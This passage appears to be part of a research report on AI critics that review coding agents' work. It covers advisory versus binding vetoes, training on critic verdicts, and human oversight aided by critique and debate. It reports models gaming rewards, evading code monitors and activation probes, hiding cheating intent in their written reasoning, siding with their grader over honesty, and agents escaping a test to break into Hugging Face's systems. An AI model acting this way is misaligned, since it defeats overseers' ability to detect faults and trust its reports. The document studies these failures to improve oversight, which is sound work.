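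The better rule therefore depends on how good the developer's proposals are. If 80% of portfolio proposals are correct, 5% are violations and 15% are improvable, the gate with Mistral-Small-24B as the critic raises the rate of best decisions by 0.80 × 40.6 − 0.15 × 87.5, or about 19 points. If only 30% are correct and 65% are improvable, it lowers the rate by about 45 points. Leaving violations aside, the gate is better with this critic when more than 68% of portfolio proposals are correct. With Qwen3-8B, the threshold is 46%. The argument for letting a critic of fixed ability freely rewrite coding agents' work therefore gets weaker as the agents improve.

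The rate of best decisions counts a broken rule and a slightly inferior choice as equal failures, so it understates the gate's value to a team that cares more about broken rules. In an even mix of the three states, the gate raised the share of portfolio decisions that obeyed the rules by 28.5 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and by 4.2 with Mistral-Small-24B.

Ali also let the models write their own proposals for the policy tasks. Very few were correct (8 of 96 for Qwen3-8B and 4 for Mistral-Small-24B), and most were improvable. Compared with no review, broad override fixed 2 decisions and spoiled 7 with Qwen3-8B, while the gate fixed 1 and spoiled none. With Mistral-Small-24B, broad override fixed 6 and spoiled 4, while the gate fixed none and spoiled none. The gate was safe in these cases largely because it had little effect on whether decisions were correct.

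The critic may have spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals because it assumed it was supposed to suggest a change. The original form asked it to recommend an option, though it could repeat the developer's choice. Ali therefore reran 48 of the policy tasks with an explicit menu of "retain", "replace" and "escalate".

These three words stopped Qwen3-8B from spoiling correct work, since it retained all 48 correct proposals. But they made it too passive, and it also retained all 48 improvable proposals and 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral-Small-24B remained as intrusive as before. It replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the rule. It found the best option for 30 of the 48 improvable proposals, while introducing five new violations.

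Neither critic ever chose to escalate. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a similar pattern in critics that weigh evidence for and against a claim. These critics could return a verdict that favoured neither side but did so too rarely. When asked to list the evidence before ruling, most critics usually included material against their own verdict in the same exchange, although two open-weight critics did so in fewer than half of such cases. Giving critics an "unsure" option may therefore do little to bring hard cases to a person. A team could instead send a case to a person whenever two runs of the critic disagree, which does not depend on the critic reporting doubt.

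Asking for a fuller record did not reliably help either. When Ali required critics to copy out the total distance for their recommended policy, Qwen3-8B found the best option 17 times in 288, down from 23. Mistral-Small-24B improved from 24 to 34, but it followed the rule less often and produced 38 answers that the software could not read.

The gate depends on a program that can check the critic's evidence, which is easy when the task is a table of seven options. The shop could build something similar for security faults. Its critic would have to supply a test in which one customer's account alters another customer's order, and the gate would block the proposed change only if the test succeeded. No such test exists for a confusing design, and a gate with an incomplete rule would reliably protect the wrong thing. The critics' failure rates are even less likely to carry over to other settings.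 In an easier version of the policy tasks, where only one option obeyed the rule, Qwen3-8B spoiled 8 of 96 correct proposals and Mistral-Small-24B spoiled 5 of 96.

### The missing comparison between advisory and binding instructions

No known experiment gives a critic the same work twice and tells it once that its verdict is advisory and once that it is binding. Gupta and colleagues varied what would happen to the model under review, and Ali applied the advisory and binding rules to reviews the critics had already written. We therefore don't know whether the power to block makes an AI critic more cautious, harsher or less willing to mention a tentative doubt.

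A cheap experiment could compare critics given three different sets of instructions. The first would state that the developer may merge despite the critic's findings, and the second that the developer cannot merge until the critic withdraws them. The third would include a note of the same length unrelated to authority, to separate the effect of authority from that of extra text. The work under review should contain known faults, so that researchers can tell whether a critic needs more evidence before objecting or is worse at judging the work. Critics should also be free to write comments of any strength, because a safe-or-unsafe label cannot show whether they have stopped giving tentative warnings.

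If the effect is small, such a study would need more items than earlier studies used. Suppose binding authority lowers the hit rate by 3 percentage points, and the two sets of instructions produce different verdicts on 10% of faulty items, counting changes in either direction. Researchers would then need about 870 faulty items for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Gupta and colleagues had 150 borderline responses from each of their two safety benchmarks.

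## Experiments that use a critic's verdict as a training signal

A veto stops one piece of work but doesn't change the model that wrote it. A company that trains its own coding agent can also use the critic's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. This gives the critic more authority than even a veto without appeal, because its verdicts shape the agent's later work, including work the critic never reads.

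### How a missed fault becomes a habit

The model makes several attempts at a task, the critic judges each one, and a program converts the verdicts into rewards. Training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), how fast a behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is and how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. A rare behaviour with a high reward therefore spreads slowly at first and then quickly.

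Suppose the online shop trains its coding agent on features that need an ownership check. Some attempts include a proper check. Others have no check, and the critic flags 80% of these. A few include a fake check that approves everyone, and the critic flags only 10% of these, the same rate at which it wrongly flags sound code. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it works and the critic does not flag it, and 0 otherwise. Proper checks are hard to fit into the shop's old code, so sound attempts work only 60% of the time, while faulty ones always work. The average reward is 0.54 for sound code (0.6 × 0.9), 0.20 for a missing check and 0.90 for a fake one.

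In the table, each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by e raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Sound | Missing check | Fake check | Attempts the critic flags | Critic's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 37% | 77% |
| 5 | 76% | 9% | 15% | 16% | 36% |
| 10 | 45% | 1% | 54% | 11% | 11% |
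| 15 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 10% | 10% |

Training helps at first, as the share of faulty attempts falls from 40% to 24% in five rounds. But fake checks keep spreading, and after 15 rounds 88% of attempts contain one. The share of attempts that the critic flags falls throughout, so a team that watched only this figure would think the model was steadily improving. The critic's hit rate falls sharply, even though the critic has not changed, because training has replaced the faults it catches with faults it misses. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier research that found a similar turning point, after which further training against one scoring model lowered the score from a more trusted one.

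The fake check spreads because it earns more reward than honest work. If the agent could write sound code that worked every time, both would earn 0.90 and neither would spread at the other's expense. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives a general version of this result. A penalty for detected cheating can restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty favours concealed cheating if the agent gives up less reward to conceal the cheating than the penalty would take away, and if concealed cheating earns more than honest work. Honest work earns nothing on an impossible task, so if the agent gives up little reward to cheat and hide it, only near-certain detection removes the cheating.

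### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They gave it programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests, and penalised attempts that a critic flagged as cheating. One critic was a much larger language model that read the code. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activity. The researchers set both to flag about 5% of honest attempts, and repeated each training run ten times with the data in a different order each time.

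Most runs still ended in cheating. With the language-model critic, 29% of cheating attempts followed the code with an explanation, up from 5% in training without a critic, and 21% printed labelled test cases, also up from 5%. The critic was slightly more likely to miss cheating in attempts with these features. The correlations were too small for any single trick to explain the critic's failure, but the changes show that the model adapted to the critic. With the probe, the model first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later, the model's internal activity also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

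Wong and colleagues also built artificial critics that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The critics with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than realistic critics whose accuracy before training was at least as high. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so it can respond only to its average reward. With the 90% critic, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25.

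The share of known faults that a critic catches in a fixed set poorly predicts how well it will work in training. A team could instead train a small model against the critic and measure that share again on the model's outputs. More capable critics lost less accuracy in this comparison, but letting the critic reason before its verdict helped one model and harmed another.

But evasion is not inevitable. Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to design better interventions for two other tasks, answering patients' questions and writing biographies. Some of these reduced cheating to its level before training. Including easier problems also reduced cheating on the programming task, as one would expect from Hochberg's argument. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed cheating more but were more likely to teach evasion. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*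 (2025) found that three conditions favour honesty when a lie detector influences training: a more accurate detector, less exploration of new behaviour, and a stronger pull towards an honest reference model.

### Penalties on what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reveals that a model plans to cheat. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to discourage such plans by penalising a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. Hochberg recounts that, with prolonged training, the model continued to cheat but no longer revealed its intent. Baker and colleagues concluded that companies may need to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

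Google later made a similar observation when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

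If cheating rose in proportion to those features, there would have been 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. Cases that the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while cases it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. A critic that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, such wording stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in such wording, but it does not show that the penalty caused the increase in cheating, which can also grow without a penalty.

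For a team that relies on a critic, the lost information may matter more than the extra cheating. Before training, the critic could read both the code and the agent's account of writing it. After training, the critic has less information, and so does anyone who later investigates a fault.

### Models that side with their grader

A model might learn a trick that works on only one critic, or it might learn a more general habit of working out what any critic rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the general habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The paper calls whatever scores a model's outputs its grader, which may be a critic or a set of automatic tests.

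A model that optimizes for its grader's approval is hard to tell from one that pursues what its makers intended, because both behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite claims. In one test, one copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

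| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in most cases, so its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

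Later versions might be more responsive to documents of any kind. To check this, Højmark and colleagues set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, across 14 coding evaluations. The model's preferences between these authorities changed little during training, while its tendency to side with the grader generally grew. A separate model that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

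These results come from one o3 training run without the safety training that released models normally receive. Safety training may not remove the habit, though, because a model that correctly predicts which answer the safety grader will score highly gets the full reward regardless of how it reached that answer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. If a company divides its training equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1% of attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn it in nearly all of them. Using many different critics may therefore protect against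 a trick that fools one of them but still encourage the habit of studying critics.

Predictions of this kind are more reliable about the direction of a change than its size. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during training on school mathematics problems. Whether a feature initially correlated with higher reward predicted the direction in which it would change, but not how far or by what path.

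### Why companies train on verdicts anyway

Training on verdicts is standard practice because it improves models and people cannot judge enough outputs to train on. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a common recipe in which a critic or a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) scores new outputs over many rounds. One recent training run generated more than 100 million attempts. At one minute each, people would need more than 800 working years to judge them all.

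Automatic tests can score some of these attempts, such as programs and mathematical answers, but nobody can write such a test for good medical advice or a clear essay. For this kind of work, companies give the critic a rubric, a list of criteria to check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the practice from Constitutional AI, an early method of training models on fixed written principles, to rubrics for individual questions in medicine and science and for agents' work.

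The method can improve a model's character as well as its skill. In 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment benchmarks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open-weight model but found much weaker effects on others.

Better critics increase these gains. *RAR^2* (2026) had critics judge the same medical answer repeatedly and found that more than 40% of the training signal came from criteria on which their verdicts changed. Filtering out these criteria improved the trained models. Making the critic always choose its most likely wording also made its verdicts more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. Consistent mistakes may be worse for training than random ones, because the model can learn to exploit them.

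### Rewarding an honest report separately

A company could also ask a model to report its own faults, but the model will learn to hide them if admitting them lowers its reward. OpenAI's work on "confessions" (December 2025) addresses this by rewarding the model's answer separately from a report on its own conduct, which it writes afterwards. The report earns a reward for honesty, and nothing in it can lower the reward for the answer. NASA's aviation scheme likewise keeps pilots' reports away from the authority that can punish them.

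Separating the answer's reward from the report's can make honesty the better strategy for the agent. Suppose the shop's agent has left a fault in its answer. The critic would find the fault 30% of the time unaided, but confirms it 90% of the time if the agent admits it, because the critic then knows where to look. The agent can earn 1 for the answer and 1 for the report. If admitting the fault forfeits the answer's reward, an honest agent averages 0.9, all from the report. An agent that denies the fault earns both rewards whenever the critic misses it, for an average of 1.4. With separate rewards, the agent averages 0.7 for the answer either way, but it averages 0.9 for the report if it admits the fault and 0.7 if it denies it.

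This works only if the critic confirms admitted faults more often than it misses hidden ones. A model also cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed. The faulty answer still earns 0.7, so a confession reveals the fault but does not discourage it. If the company later used confessions to decide which answers to penalise, the model would again have a reason to hide its faults.

OpenAI has since introduced a different reward for honesty, which gives the model an alternative to cheating. In July 2026, some of its agents escaped a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their shared message board. Hochberg reports that OpenAI is now expanding its graders to also reward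 a model for correctly reporting that a task is broken, asking what an unclear task means, or stopping without causing harm.

Hochberg's model shows how hard it is to set the size of such a reward. Suppose concealed cheating earns 0.7 on average after costs, and honest work earns 0.9 if the task is solvable and nothing if it is not. A report that the task is impossible earns 0.95, but the company checks half of all reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false. An agent then earns the most from honest work if it thinks the chance that the task is impossible is below 22%, and from reporting the task if it thinks that chance is above about 47%. Between these values, concealed cheating still earns the most. If the company checked only a quarter of the reports, cheating would never be the best choice, but the agent would give up and report any task it thought was more than 16% likely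 to be impossible.

### Rejecting work without training on the rejection

A block does not change the agent's weights, so by itself it does not train the agent to hide faults. An agent that sees the critic's objections may adjust its next draft, but those adjustments do not necessarily carry over to other tasks. Blocks can still affect training indirectly. If the shop later trains its agent on all the merged changes, the agent will learn from what the critic let through. Picking the version of the agent that receives the fewest blocks has a similar effect, because it favours the version whose faults the critic is worst at catching.

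For this reason, Hochberg proposes an independent critic that isn't used to train a model or choose between versions of it. In the shop's example, suppose a second critic flags sound code and missing checks at the same rates as the first but catches half of the fake checks. At the start, both critics flag about 37% of attempts. After 15 rounds, the training critic flags 10% and the independent one 45%. The shop would see from the growing gap that its agent had learned to satisfy the training critic without writing safer code.

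*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a similar check. Every 20 training steps, a stronger critic from a different model family scores the same responses as the training critic, and the researchers watch whether the gap between the two scores grows. A constant gap is not a warning sign, since one critic may be stricter. The check fails if both critics miss the same faults, and critics from different companies often share errors, so a person would still need to inspect some of the work that both critics pass.

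Keeping a critic out of training can also let the model earn reward for misconduct that the company has already detected. When OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag an attempt, the company keeps it in training and leaves its reward unchanged, because penalising it might teach the model to conceal its behaviour. A company can limit the harm by repairing the loophole that let the misconduct earn reward, which removes the reward from detected and undetected cases alike. In Hochberg's model, such a repair never favours concealment, though in practice companies can repair only the loopholes they know about.

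## Experiments with human decision-makers aided by AI critics and debaters

A person who inspects work after an AI critic may correct the critic's mistakes or repeat them. Researchers have studied this in experiments where an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Many of these experiments also report the AI's accuracy alone, which is how accurate a binding verdict would be, provided the AI gives the same verdict whether or not it is binding. If people aided by the AI are more accurate than the AI alone, leaving the final decision to them improves accuracy.

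### Critics that help people find faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When someone had written a summary to mislead readers, people with critiques also found the planted flaws 50% more often.

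For every 100 flaws that unaided people found, aided people listed about 150. Roughly 100 of those came straight from the model, and aided people found only about 50 themselves. They may have skipped flaws that the model had already listed, or searched less carefully.

Saunders and colleagues' measurements also suggest that a model can recognise some flawed answers but not explain what is wrong with them. This limits a critic that only advises, because a person can do little with an unexplained warning. A critic with a veto could block the work without an explanation, but nobody could easily check whether it was right.

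McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They had access to a critic and tried to insert bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated whether each one caught the bug or reported problems that were trivial or did not exist. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

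The inserted bugs gave contractors a known fault to look for in each critique. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when the code was unaltered, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

When CriticGPT reviews new code, a search procedure compares 28 drafts and picks the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages it comments on.

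A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which contain more real bugs but also more made-up problems. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for people rating ChatGPT's answers. The harm from a false alarm depends on the critic's authority, so a team might choose a larger bonus for a critic that only comments than for one that can block.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. These joint reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, though more than reviews by people alone. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they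 were more useful for removing false alarms than for finding what the critic had missed.

CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a reviewer rechecked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and some reviewers may have accepted its objections too readily. Even so, reviewers found no problem that serious in the other 76%. If they were right, giving CriticGPT a veto would have wrongly rejected about three of these answers for each one it rightly rejected.

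### Advice from one adviser or two opponents

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different way to help people judge AI. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The paper tested debate only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits.

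Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer and the decision-maker can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. In the online shop, a consultant might argue that the new address code is safe. In a debate, a second model would argue that it is unsafe, and could quote the line where the ownership check should be.

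*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy on questions about science fiction stories. The advisers had read the story, while the decision-makers saw only arguments and short verified quotations. Debate led to better decisions than consultancy when the advisers were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Decision-makers were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time.

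The mistakes in consultancy and debate had different causes. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the decision-maker failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the decision-maker stopped after one round. The problems in debate seem easier to fix, since better debaters would miss less evidence and a rule could require a second round.

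In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved AI debaters' results by generating many arguments and selecting the most persuasive. In tests with AI decision-makers, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate decisions, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. A company that relies on a single critic's advice may therefore make worse decisions as the critic becomes more persuasive, unless the critic also becomes more accurate.

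In both of these studies, the decision-maker could not read the story, so some of the benefit came from learning what was in it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with AI models in place of human decision-makers. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the decision-maker could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over having the decision-maker answer alone. A code owner who can open every file is closer to that situation than to the one in the story experiments.

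More recent experiments tested people who already held an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief.

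| Advisers and task | People's accuracy without advice | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human debaters, stories | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, stories | near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 61% (consultancy group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, scientific topics | 51% (consultancy group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

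Consultancy failed in Rahman and colleagues' study because people could tell good advice from bad somewhat, but not well enough to benefit from a consultant that was wrong half the time. People who were initially right gave up the right answer in 71 of the 140 sessions in which the consultant contradicted them. People who were initially wrong switched to the right answer in 62 of the 83 sessions in which the consultant correctly contradicted them.

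Accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debate group rose by 16 percentage points, but it started well below chance, and with about 90 people, the final 58% is not clearly better than guessing. Voting helped more, with the majority right 62.5% of the time when groups voted after seeing a debate, up from 43.1% before it. In a separate test, discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A team that wants several people to check a difficult finding may do better to collect their votes separately than to hold a meeting.

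Rhetoric still sways people who judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical style moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

AI decision-makers have benefited less consistently than people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairings of a strong model that solved problems and a weaker decision-maker that judged the solutions, and added a critic to each. The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the decision-maker at telling right answers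 from wrong and the decision-maker checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In those pairings, the share of wrong answers that the decision-maker accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right answers as before.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If the same holds for people, an ordinary advisory critic could provide much of the benefit of a full debate without the extra rounds. But the critic would have to provide information that the decision-maker lacks, and she would have to check it.

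### A verdict that binds the debaters

A debate's outcome can be binding on the debaters even when it is only advice to whoever uses the answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the decision-maker's final probability for their answer. If she gave one answer 80%, its debater scored −0.32 and the opponent −2.32. Human debaters competed in a ranking based on these scores. When the debaters are AI models in training, the verdict can set their reward and so change their weights.

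In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in this way on mathematics problems. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, and with the critic it stayed high as training continued. Training against an exact answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the checker.

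However, the critic also learned to exploit the weaker model's preference for long arguments. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain complicated faults. Tying the critic's reward to the verdict had therefore changed its feedback, even though the critic had no power to block anything.

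### How people repeat an AI's mistakes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss problems that the machine did not flag. The shop's code owner would make an error of commission if she rejected sound code because the critic objected to it. Giving the critic a veto does not prevent errors of omission, because the critic blocks only what it flags.

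Much of the modern account comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review distinguished complacency (a tendency to rely on automated advice) from bias (a tendency to adopt it without checking), and explained both by how people divide their attention. People who are busy with other demands, such as code owners with forty pull requests waiting, are especially likely to skip the check.

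According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest measurement of how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Most had few problems when the suggestions were right, so they could do the task, but many did not trust their own reading over the machine's.

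*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but this figure cannot be compared with the fall among the radiologists, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

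Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias than these results suggest. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts do tasks that matched their jobs, while many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. Still, the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues showed automation bias on a familiar task, so expertise does not reliably prevent it.

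Randomised trials with language models have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three trials with doctors:

- In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.
- In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. They did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.
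- In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis both when it gave its opinion before the doctor and when it gave it afterwards. Again, the doctor and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

The benefit of AI advice also depends on who gets it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the AI's answers were biased. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials in this field use written cases. These trials therefore leave out the interruptions of an ordinary working day.

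### Attempts to reduce automation bias

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the person then has to do the whole task, which took the contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study about 50 minutes per review, so a team that uses a critic to save time would lose much of the benefit. The team could require a first decision only for a sample of changes, or for code that handles payments and personal data.

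Answering a question before consulting an AI does not always make people good judges of the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answered alone, talked to a chatbot and then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually right, and it answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always adopting the chatbot's answer.

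Half of the participants also read AI arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them less inclined to adopt the chatbot's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the difference could be due to chance. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well. In a second study, people who checked the AI's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

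Explanations can also make over-reliance worse. *AI Consilium* cites a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations useful when checking the AI's output is much easier than doing the task. A critic could meet that condition by supplying the kind of test an evidence gate requires, which the code owner can run in a minute. A fluent paragraph about security might persuade her without giving her anything to check.

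There is less evidence on the effect of holding people accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias, but gives no effect size. Recchia and colleagues told some participants about a £6 bonus for questioning the chatbot in ways that another AI could successfully imitate, and found no significant effect on their accuracy. This was a weak test of accountability because the bonus did not depend directly on getting answers right. The result is also of little use for predicting how a code owner would behave if she had to answer for faults she merged. She might reject more code, including sound code.

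A team can also use the decision-maker's confidence to choose which cases need another look. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people were at least 75% confident in their decisions on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those decisions were right. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on only about 77% of the rest, so a second reviewer could concentrate on those cases. However, this review would miss confident mistakes, which automation bias tends to produce.

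### When a person's final say adds accuracy

Leaving the final say with a person adds accuracy if she corrects more of the AI's errors than she introduces. Let a be the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, c the share of its wrong verdicts that she corrects, and s the share of its right verdicts that she spoils. Her final say adds accuracy when

(1 − a) × c > a × s.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the chatbot's answers were wrong 192 times and right 576 times. Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases, so c was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they ended up wrong in about 103 of the 576, so s was about 18%. At these rates, giving a person the final say improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 68% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a person who corrects the same share of its errors improves accuracy only by ending up wrong in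 less than about 2% of the cases it gets right.

Even the 37.5% overstates how well participants detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly.

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, likewise found that the benefit of combining people and AI depended on which was better at the task. The combination usually outperformed either alone when people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and current models are better than people at many more tasks.

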